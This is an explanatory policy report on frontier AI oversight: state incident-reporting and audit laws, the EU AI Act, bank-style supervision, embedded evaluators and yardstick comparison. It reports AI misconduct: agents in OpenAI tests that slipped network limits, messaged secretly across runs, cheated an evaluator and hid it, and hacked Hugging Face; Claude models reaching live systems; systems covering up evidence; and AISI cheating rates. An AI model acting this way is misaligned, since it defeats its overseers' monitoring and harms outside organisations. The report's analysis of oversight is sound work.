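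New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. Each company files a disclosure statement naming its main owners and three contacts for officials, and renews it every two years in New York or every year in Illinois. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a disclosure statement there. Neither law gives officials grounds to refuse a complete statement because they think the company is unsafe, so registration gives them less control than a licence would. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. New York has opened an online registration portal, and its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will run the scheme. Both states divide the cost of administration among the registered companies. Because there are so few, each will pay a noticeable share of its regulator's budget.

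The EU AI Act imposes four main duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. That detail is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the duties.

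### What counts as an incident

A reporting deadline matters only if the event is one that the law covers. The three states list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
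- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these covers a near miss. If a foreign state stole a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. It also would not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers, as long as the damage stayed below the catastrophic level and the agent had not deceived the developer. Even if the agent had deceived the developer, the developer would be the first to judge whether the risk had materially increased. These omissions are serious because near misses are the main evidence a regulator can hope to get about catastrophes that have never happened.

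The states also count their reporting deadlines from different events. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. (CSIS gives the Illinois limit as 15 days, but the enacted limit is 72 hours.) Illinois's starting point is the better rule because a company can't postpone its report by prolonging an internal investigation. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer either knows enough to form that belief or determines that an incident has occurred. Its law doesn't specify which applies if the two dates differ, so a developer might argue for the later one.

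The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so the definition does not cover a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone. Article 3(49) lists death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The definition also refers to a malfunctioning AI *system*, meaning a product built around a model, whereas the duties on frontier developers concern the *model*, so it is unclear how the definition applies to a model that a company is still testing.

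The Code of Practice, whose drafting the Commission's AI Office organised, partly closes this gap. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category comes from the Code, although CSIS treats it as part of the Act's own definition. This matters if someone steals a model and no harm has followed. A company that signed the Code has promised to report the theft within five days, while one that didn't sign could argue that it doesn't have to report yet. The Code's deadlines do not clearly cover a model that gets around its developer's monitoring, which the American laws cover in the worst cases.

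The public will learn little from these reports. The states exempt them from freedom-of-information requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few developers that almost any specific detail would identify the company, so officials may have to leave out what other developers most need to know. All three laws do allow officials to share the reports with other parts of government.

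Officials can also learn of problems from employees. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. New York legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act before it became law. California's rules for staff define an incident more broadly than its rules for companies, as they include model theft that results in property damage. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage these incidents, although other whistleblower laws may protect their colleagues.

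### Who checks what developers report

Mandatory outside checks have been the hardest provision to pass. California legislators added a requirement for them to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. New York's bill originally included a similar requirement but lost it after fierce opposition. On outside evaluation, both laws now require developers only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. The law firm Cooley's commentary *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as the start of a shift from relying on developers' own accounts to verifying them.

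Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviation, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

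The audit covers only the section of the Act that contains the framework and publication duties, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in another section, so the audit does not cover them. The Attorney General and the state agency receive a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and the developer may still redact the report when they ask for access to it. Officials may therefore be unable to read the most informative passages.

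Because there are so few frontier AI developers, an auditor that specialises in them will have perhaps ten possible clients, and losing one could cost it much of its income. The law forbids tying the auditor's fee to the audit's result, but it lets the developer choose its auditor and replace it the next year. It is also unclear who will do the audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that a private market for independent assurance doesn't yet exist, and that government should do the checking until one develops.

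California is trying to build a market for independent AI audits. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations". These organisations must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models, and the state will have procedures for suspending them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. But the final text of the bill, in *SB 813* (2026) from the legislation tracker GovBuddy, specifies that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The main incentive to hire one is that if someone sues over harm from a model, the court can consider that the developer passed an audit, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

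New York relies more on officials. DIGIT will review the safety frameworks with help from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so whether it can evaluate a model thoroughly will depend on the access they grant.

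In Europe, signatories of the Code must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. The second exception could become important if qualified evaluators remain as scarce as ARI believes.

### What the federal government has added

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports, testing before release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law when Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, described them in autumn 2026. The executive branch has preferred voluntary arrangements, including a June 2026 order under which companies can choose to give the government early access to their models.

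The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not legally enforceable. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored the auditor's findings would face no penalty under the accord.

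A federal law could also weaken the state rules. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws the administration considers burdensome, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge such laws in court. California and New York already let developers meet state incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule, if officials designate one. Illinois would accept compliance with a designated federal regime in place of its whole Act, but only if that regime also required independent audits.

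### Does any law require a framework to be good enough?

ARI claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks of frontier AI. If this is right, officials can assess compliance but have no legal basis for acting on an adequacy assessment, even if it finds the framework weak.

For the three American states, the claim is essentially correct. Their laws do require a framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the developer judges what is adequate. Suppose a company promised extra safeguards only for models that could design a new pathogen without human help. A model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen would fall below that threshold. The company could publish this framework, follow it exactly and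 pass an Illinois audit. It could also weaken a stricter framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

State officials do have some indirect leverage. A developer would break the law if its framework left out one of the ten required topics, or if it made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The rule on false statements could apply to a developer that called its safeguards sufficient when its own tests showed otherwise, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's office can also make rules to implement the RAISE Act. The examples in the statute all concern reporting and publication, so a court might well reject a rule that set a minimum level of safety. DIGIT and the Binghamton centre can tell a company that its framework is poor, and public criticism may have some effect,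 but the law does not clearly let them demand a better one.

SB 813 comes closer to an adequacy assessment because its verification organisations need expertise in judging a model's risks as well as in checking paperwork, but developers don't have to hire one.

ARI's claim is too strong for the European Union. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and ensure adequate cybersecurity, regardless of their own frameworks. Article 93 lets the Commission require further safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The Code of Practice leaves more to the companies, since each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the signatory must explain to the AI Office why it thinks a model meets those criteria, and this explanation resembles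 a short safety case.

The Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough, so the strength of the duty depends on how firmly the Commission applies it. Even so, the developer whose pathogen framework passed an audit in Illinois could be in breach of European law.

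## How can a regulator see what happens inside a developer?

Under the laws now in force or about to take effect, officials learn about a developer mainly from documents that its own staff write. Regulators of banks and nuclear plants go much further. They practise supervision, which gives officials continuing access to a firm and wide discretion over how to respond to what they find. Supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where failures are very damaging and there are few firms. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and its central bank, the Federal Reserve, has limited its fullest supervision to eight banking groups. There are perhaps five to ten frontier AI developers, about as many as those banking groups.

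### How bank supervision works

Most of a bank supervisor's work is reading. The largest American banks send supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business lines and risks. Supervisors can demand almost any other document, sit in on internal meetings and question employees at any level. They meet directors and managers regularly and ask open questions, such as how someone became comfortable with a particular decision. Bank staff may not discuss business on personal email or messaging apps, because supervisors need to be able to read those conversations later.

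Each of the largest banks has its own team of supervisors. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach et al., 2015) reports that these teams had 15 to 20 people in 2014. At that size, covering five to ten AI developers would take 75 to 200 people. Each team gets to know its bank's systems and personalities, and both sides expect to deal with each other for years, which discourages either from behaving badly. The team mostly checks whether the bank has a good process for finding and controlling its risks. It examines the raw data when a question is especially important or an answer seems misleading. Much of this work can be done off-site. Some American examiners work permanently in bank offices, but British supervisors generally don't.

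American examiners usually report a problem to the bank in a confidential letter, which sets out what the bank must fix and by when. If the bank does too little, officials can restrict its growth, fine it, issue a public order or press its board to sign a formal agreement. Confidentiality makes banks more willing to share bad news and lets officials deal with a weakness without frightening depositors, but it also prevents the public from seeing whether supervisors follow up. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time.

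### The case for supervising AI developers

Wills proposes a similar regime for AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would first get regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results, then ask for more information about anything that worried them. At first they would mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

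Supervision lets officials learn before they write detailed rules. Wills regards many of the most serious risks as still speculative, and supervision lets a government watch them closely without restricting developers yet. Supervision also covers the months before a release, when a company may already be using a powerful new model to build the next one.

His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, says a government should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve its aim, the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The difficulty of writing good rules for AI, or of measuring the risk of a catastrophe, supports his view that other kinds of regulation would not be enough. It is less clear that supervision could work, because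 AI developers have no agreed measure of risk. Nuclear engineers use the expected frequency of damage to a reactor's core, and banks have standard estimates of how much they might lose. Without something comparable, a supervisor of AI developers would often have to judge a novel argument with no settled method for doing so.

Wills acknowledges several other drawbacks. Officials with wide discretion may act arbitrarily or block useful products, and companies may struggle to know what will satisfy them. The supervisor may also take on so many duties that it neglects the worst risks, and the information it holds will attract hackers. Hackers have already targeted METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. METR's *Updates* records that they stole a key to some public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A government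 office with copies of unreleased models would be a much more attractive target. Supervisors can reduce the danger by examining models on the developer's premises without taking copies.

### What a supervisor might have seen at OpenAI

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that should have stayed separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes this account from a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up.

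OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the break-in publicly, on 16 July. That was four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. Outsiders got a fuller explanation only on 26 August, when OpenAI and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

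A supervisor with access to OpenAI's records might have asked in May why test systems were sending traffic they shouldn't. This might well not have helped, because the engineers who ran those systems had seen the same traffic and not understood what it meant. But an outsider would have had more time and motive to keep asking.

Supervision would probably have made more difference after the incident. After OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic chose to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and got into the live systems of real organisations. A supervisor could have ordered the same search at every developer within days. Bank regulators call this a horizontal examination. They relied on it more after the 2008 financial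 crisis because examining banks one at a time had missed the risks that spread between them.

All of this depends on reliable records. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. Supervisors could test those tools by having experts attack them. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and two people from METR and Redwood spent three weeks on OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

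### Who could do the inspecting

The people with this access needn't be civil servants. Private auditors already check company accounts, and a government could license private firms to do most of the regulating. A developer can also let outside researchers work in its offices as embedded evaluators, with nearly the same access as employees.

| Inspector | Who usually chooses it | What it can do about a danger | Main difficulty when developers are few |
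|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisors | The state | Anything the law allows, up to stopping a release | The developers employ most of the experts |
| Private auditors | The developer | Report it | Losing one client may cost much of their income |
| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from a list the state approves | Enforce their own requirements | Too few customers for real competition |
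| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Warn the company and, on some terms, the public | Access depends on the company's consent |

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues for licensed private regulators. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private companies to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would take away the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. This could bring in skills and money that governments lack. But developers would have good reason to pick a lenient regulator, so the government has to be able to tell lenient regulators from efficient ones. That is hard when the goal is to prevent a rare catastrophe, because both kinds may go decades without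 one.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from nine existing auditing regimes. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those that look inside a model, because these tests involve very sensitive information and a developer's claims are costly to verify. Private firms under public oversight could audit a developer's management and security, and could run tests that need only a model's answers. The paper also concludes that public capacity should grow with an industry's risk, size and market concentration. A jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff.

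A regulator may need a large staff even if it oversees only a few firms. Ten developers require fewer visits than a thousand, but each visit involves a larger and more complicated company. Private auditors are also less dependable when they have so few clients, so the government has to do more of the checking itself.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators have come into use without any law requiring them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access, and OpenAI made the same promise. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes the first arrangement, in which six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see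 customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. It reviews a single chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.

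UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The day-to-day access may well be similar, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or negotiate what they may publish, and its inspectors work for an authority that can make it change its practices. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Both companies also select their reviewers. METR's terms are better than those early demands, but they last only as long as Anthropic keeps its promise.

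### What METR found out about Anthropic's pace

A separate METR project, begun before the embedded arrangement, shows how much a small team can learn with good access. METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research. If AI speeds up its own development, dangerous capabilities could arrive before safeguards are ready.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, internal surveys and the amount of code that teams produced. Anthropic's two best-informed researchers on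 the subject met the METR team often. Anthropic withheld a few things that it considered too sensitive, according to METR passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's main calculation compares how quickly Anthropic's models improved on the company's version of the Epoch AI capability index before and after October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the later rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

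An outsider could not easily have reached this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released when METR published. The scores of these models make it hard to believe that progress made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that it did.

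The estimate is still rough. Other ways of doing the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. Staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Since progress has only about doubled, their answers are a poor guide to the speed of the whole company.

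METR found no strong bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. It has limited confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. A supervisor with a permanent team could have kept investigating after October.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and list what was missing, but it accepts that the public must rely on its judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that full publication would show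 other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worry METR.

That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a government supervisor in confidence. thezvi backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version, though a subpoena would be unnecessary under a supervisory regime.

Access also lets an evaluator compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less certain. Its central estimate was an acceleration factor just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that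 one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording sounded firmer than the evidence behind it, though it was hardly a lie. American state laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and officials will struggle to enforce that rule unless someone makes comparisons like this one.

METR also reviews Anthropic's safety arguments. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. But METR has no power over what happens next, and Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish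 promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against the policy.

### Who should judge whether a framework is adequate?

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint, would give that decision to the government. It covers developers that have begun or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for these developers' safety frameworks in five areas: biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, including loss of control.

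Examiners would then carry out both compliance and adequacy assessments. Government teams would test the models, while a standing team for each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's, would inspect its safety practices. Each can catch failures the other misses. For example, testers may find that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and inspectors may find that the developer never ran a required test.

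ARI expects the volume of work to outgrow the government's capacity. If a healthy market for private verification develops, it would let private verifiers take over some of the compliance work in three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. In each risk area, the government and one accredited private verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine the developer in each risk area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

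The work would shift to accredited verifiers only in risk areas where an official certifies, against fixed criteria, that there are enough of them. Even in the last phase, the government would carry out some examinations in every area, so that its staff keep their skills and can check the verifiers' findings. The government would always do adequacy assessments itself, because they help decide what the next standards should require.

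METR's work on the February risk report shows that private evaluators already examine developers' safety arguments. ARI's rule is therefore best read as a rule about who makes the binding decision. Deciding how much risk the public should bear is a political judgement, and voters can't remove a private verifier who gets it wrong. A government could still commission outside analysis before it decides.

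The later phases may never be practical. ARI would cap the share of a verifier's income that can come from any one developer, with the cap set according to the size of the market. If five developers were a verifier's only clients and all paid it equally, each would provide 20 per cent of its income. A lower cap would force verifiers to find work elsewhere. Splitting the market among several specialists for each risk area would leave each verifier with even less income. ARI seems aware of the problem, since it designed the plan to work even if the private market never develops.

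The blueprint would also legally require developers to disclose some of what METR obtained by invitation. Every quarter, developers would confidentially report how far they had automated their research, including the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that people check. They would have four business days to report a major change. Examiners who saw an imminent danger would have to report it at once, which could lead to an emergency order. The quarterly figures would be more comparable than staff members' guesses about their own productivity, but a high rate of human checking means little if reviewers approve work faster than they can understand it. ARI would therefore require developers to show that their reviewers have enough time and information to assess the work properly.

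### How to keep supervisors independent

Close contact with a firm exposes supervisors to regulatory capture. Some may hope for a better-paid job there, and others come to see things as its staff do after years in the same meetings. Both are hard to detect because supervisors have wide discretion and do most of their work in private.

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks, were afraid to speak up, and watered down their findings to reach consensus. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. The review relied on interviews at one institution, so it doesn't show how often deference changed a decision. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that another bank regulator, the Office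 of the Comptroller of the Currency, could also do more about the risk of capture.

Rotation is the standard remedy, and one proposal for banks is to move supervisors to a different firm at least every five years. That is probably too slow for AI, given that ChatGPT is only four years old. Teams would lose some of the detailed knowledge that justifies having them if their members moved frequently, so a regulator could stagger the moves by replacing a third of each team every year. ARI would require rotation for both government teams and private verifiers.

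With a second examiner, a captured supervisor can't be sure that a lenient finding will go unnoticed. Under ARI's plan, any significant difference between the two assessments triggers a review. A second assessment is especially useful when there are few developers, because officials have little else to compare the first one with. It works less well if both examiners rely on the same data from the developer, or if both hope to work there.

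Publishing reasons is harder, because supervisors promise confidentiality in return for candour. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the supervisor reads a full record of each important decision and the public gets a summary that includes who was responsible and whether anyone challenged the decision. They also want developers to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. A regulator could publish the same figure for its own interventions, along with how long its findings stay open. Outsiders could not see the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank, which would have looked alarming.

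Money is the other source of pressure. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, but they give it access to their models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so developers' money matters less to it than access, which a company can withdraw at any time. Officials with a legal right of entry don't depend on a company's permission. For private verifiers, ARI proposes that developers pay the fees into a fund that the regulator controls. Bank regulators commonly charge the firms they oversee, which is safe enough if the law fixes the charge and no firm can bargain over it.

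Paying supervisors enough may be the hardest part. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract good people at lower salaries, and ARI suggests borrowing the special pay rules of a national laboratory. Ordinary safeguards against capture make recruitment harder. A bank examiner barred from joining a supervised bank for several years can still work for thousands of other financial firms, but an AI supervisor under the same restriction would be shut out of nearly every frontier company, and the regulator would have to pay enough to make up for it.

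## Can developers be judged by comparing them with one another?

A supervisor may learn that a developer's agents exceed their permissions 9 times in every 1,000 tasks. To judge that rate, the supervisor needs to know what a careful developer could achieve. Nobody knows this in advance, but other developers' results give some idea. Regulators of monopolies have long set targets this way, which economists call yardstick comparison or yardstick competition. The method works best with many similar firms, but frontier AI has perhaps ten developers.

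### How the yardstick works

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, argues that a monopoly with a regulated price has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator will then cut its price. He proposes basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms. A firm that spends less than the others keeps the difference, and in his model every firm then cuts its costs as far as is worthwhile for society. He compares the scheme to Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, which pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis.

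To apply this to safety, a regulator would replace costs with a measured failure rate. If there are N developers and x_j is the rate of developer j, the target for developer i is the average of the others:

T_i = (sum of x_j for every j except i) / (N − 1)

Suppose a regulator counts unauthorised actions per 1,000 agent tasks at four imaginary developers, and penalises any developer whose rate is above its target.

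| Developer | Own rate | Target with all four | Target if A leaves | Target if D leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 13 | – | 10.5 |
| B | 9 | 11 | 15 | 7.5 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 13.5 | 6 |
| D | 18 | 8 | 10.5 | – |

With all four present, A and B meet their targets, while C and D miss theirs. D can't loosen its own target by performing badly, because its rate counts only towards the targets of the other three. If D halved its rate to 9, its target would stay at 8 and everyone else's would fall by 3.

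The targets change a lot when a developer leaves. If A, the safest of the four, leaves, C meets its target without changing its conduct, and if D leaves instead, B misses its target. In general, if developer k leaves, developer i's target moves by (T_i − x_k) / (N − 2). A's departure raises B's target by 4 points, but in a field of twenty with the same average it would raise it by less than half a point.

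Yardstick comparison also requires the firms to be similar. Shleifer extends his scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, so a regulator could in principle adjust for the riskier work that one developer's agents do. But the regulator has to estimate the size of the adjustment from the firms' own results. If it estimated adjustments for two such differences from four developers' results, it would have one data point left to check them against.

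The measurements must be comparable too, so all developers have to monitor their agents equally closely. The firms must also not collude, because if all four let their rates double, their targets double as well, and A and B still pass. Four companies can collude more easily than forty, perhaps without discussing it.

### What a lost comparator costs a water regulator

England and Wales have fewer than twenty large regional water companies, each a monopoly in its own area. Their economic regulator, Ofwat, compares them when it sets price limits and service requirements. According to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, Ofwat also uses comparisons at other times to monitor companies, enforce the rules and spread good practice.

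Every merger between water companies could leave the regulator with one fewer company to compare, so the law has a special test for them. As Ofwat explains, the CMA asks whether a merger is likely to prejudice the regulator's ability to compare companies. If so, the CMA can still allow it if the benefits to customers outweigh the damage or the companies offer suitable remedies. Ofwat (2016) argued for caution when Severn Trent bought the smaller Dee Valley, because a merger is likely to remove an independent company and its data from the comparison permanently.

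How much a merger harms a regulator's comparisons depends on which company disappears. In 2015 Pennon, the owner of South West Water, bought Bournemouth Water. Ofwat and Pennon each adapted the method of the 2014 price review to quantify the effect of losing Bournemouth as a comparator. After an in-depth investigation, the CMA cleared the merger, concluding that it was not likely to prejudice Ofwat's comparisons.

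The CMA reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, when Pennon bought SES Water. Its *Summary of phase 1 decision* found that Ofwat's cost models were likely to become less precise. It added that the benchmark might shift if a high or low performer dropped out, and that Ofwat could lose a company whose customers had unusual household bills and levels of deprivation. In the four-developer example, too, the damage came from losing the best and worst performers.

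The CMA proposed that Ofwat keep separate cost and performance figures for SES. *Our response to CMA's consultation*, from CCW, which represents water customers, supported the idea. Separate figures preserve the data, but SES is no longer an independent comparator because it now shares an owner with another water company. If two frontier developers merged, a regulator would face the same problem with far fewer comparators left. The regulator should also not expect too much of comparison, which did not keep Thames Water out of severe financial trouble.

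### Comparing models on the same tests

The best recent comparison of AI developers is *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, which covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In each task, a model had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system within set rules. A model cheated if it broke those rules or went outside the task's scope, for example by searching the internet for the answer. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A second AI model read the record of each run and marked any attempt to cheat.

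*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports 475 runs per model. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
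| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

OpenAI's average rate is about 12.7 per cent and Anthropic's is about 8.4 per cent. With only two developers, each one's target under the yardstick formula is the other's rate. OpenAI would have to cut its rate by a third, while Anthropic could let its rate rise by half and still meet its target.

Each model's rate has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, so the results don't reliably separate GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.7. The gap between the two companies' averages is harder to attribute to chance, though the runs may not be fully independent. Each model probably attempted the same tasks repeatedly, since The Decoder describes AISI's suite as having 95 such tasks and 475 is five times 95.

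Unequal access to the models' reasoning is a more serious difficulty. The monitoring model checked both reasoning and actions, but AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any down for the step at which it cheated. The monitor may therefore have missed more cheating by some models than by others. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds. A single rate also counts looking up an answer the same as attacking the computer that runs the test, which is more alarming.

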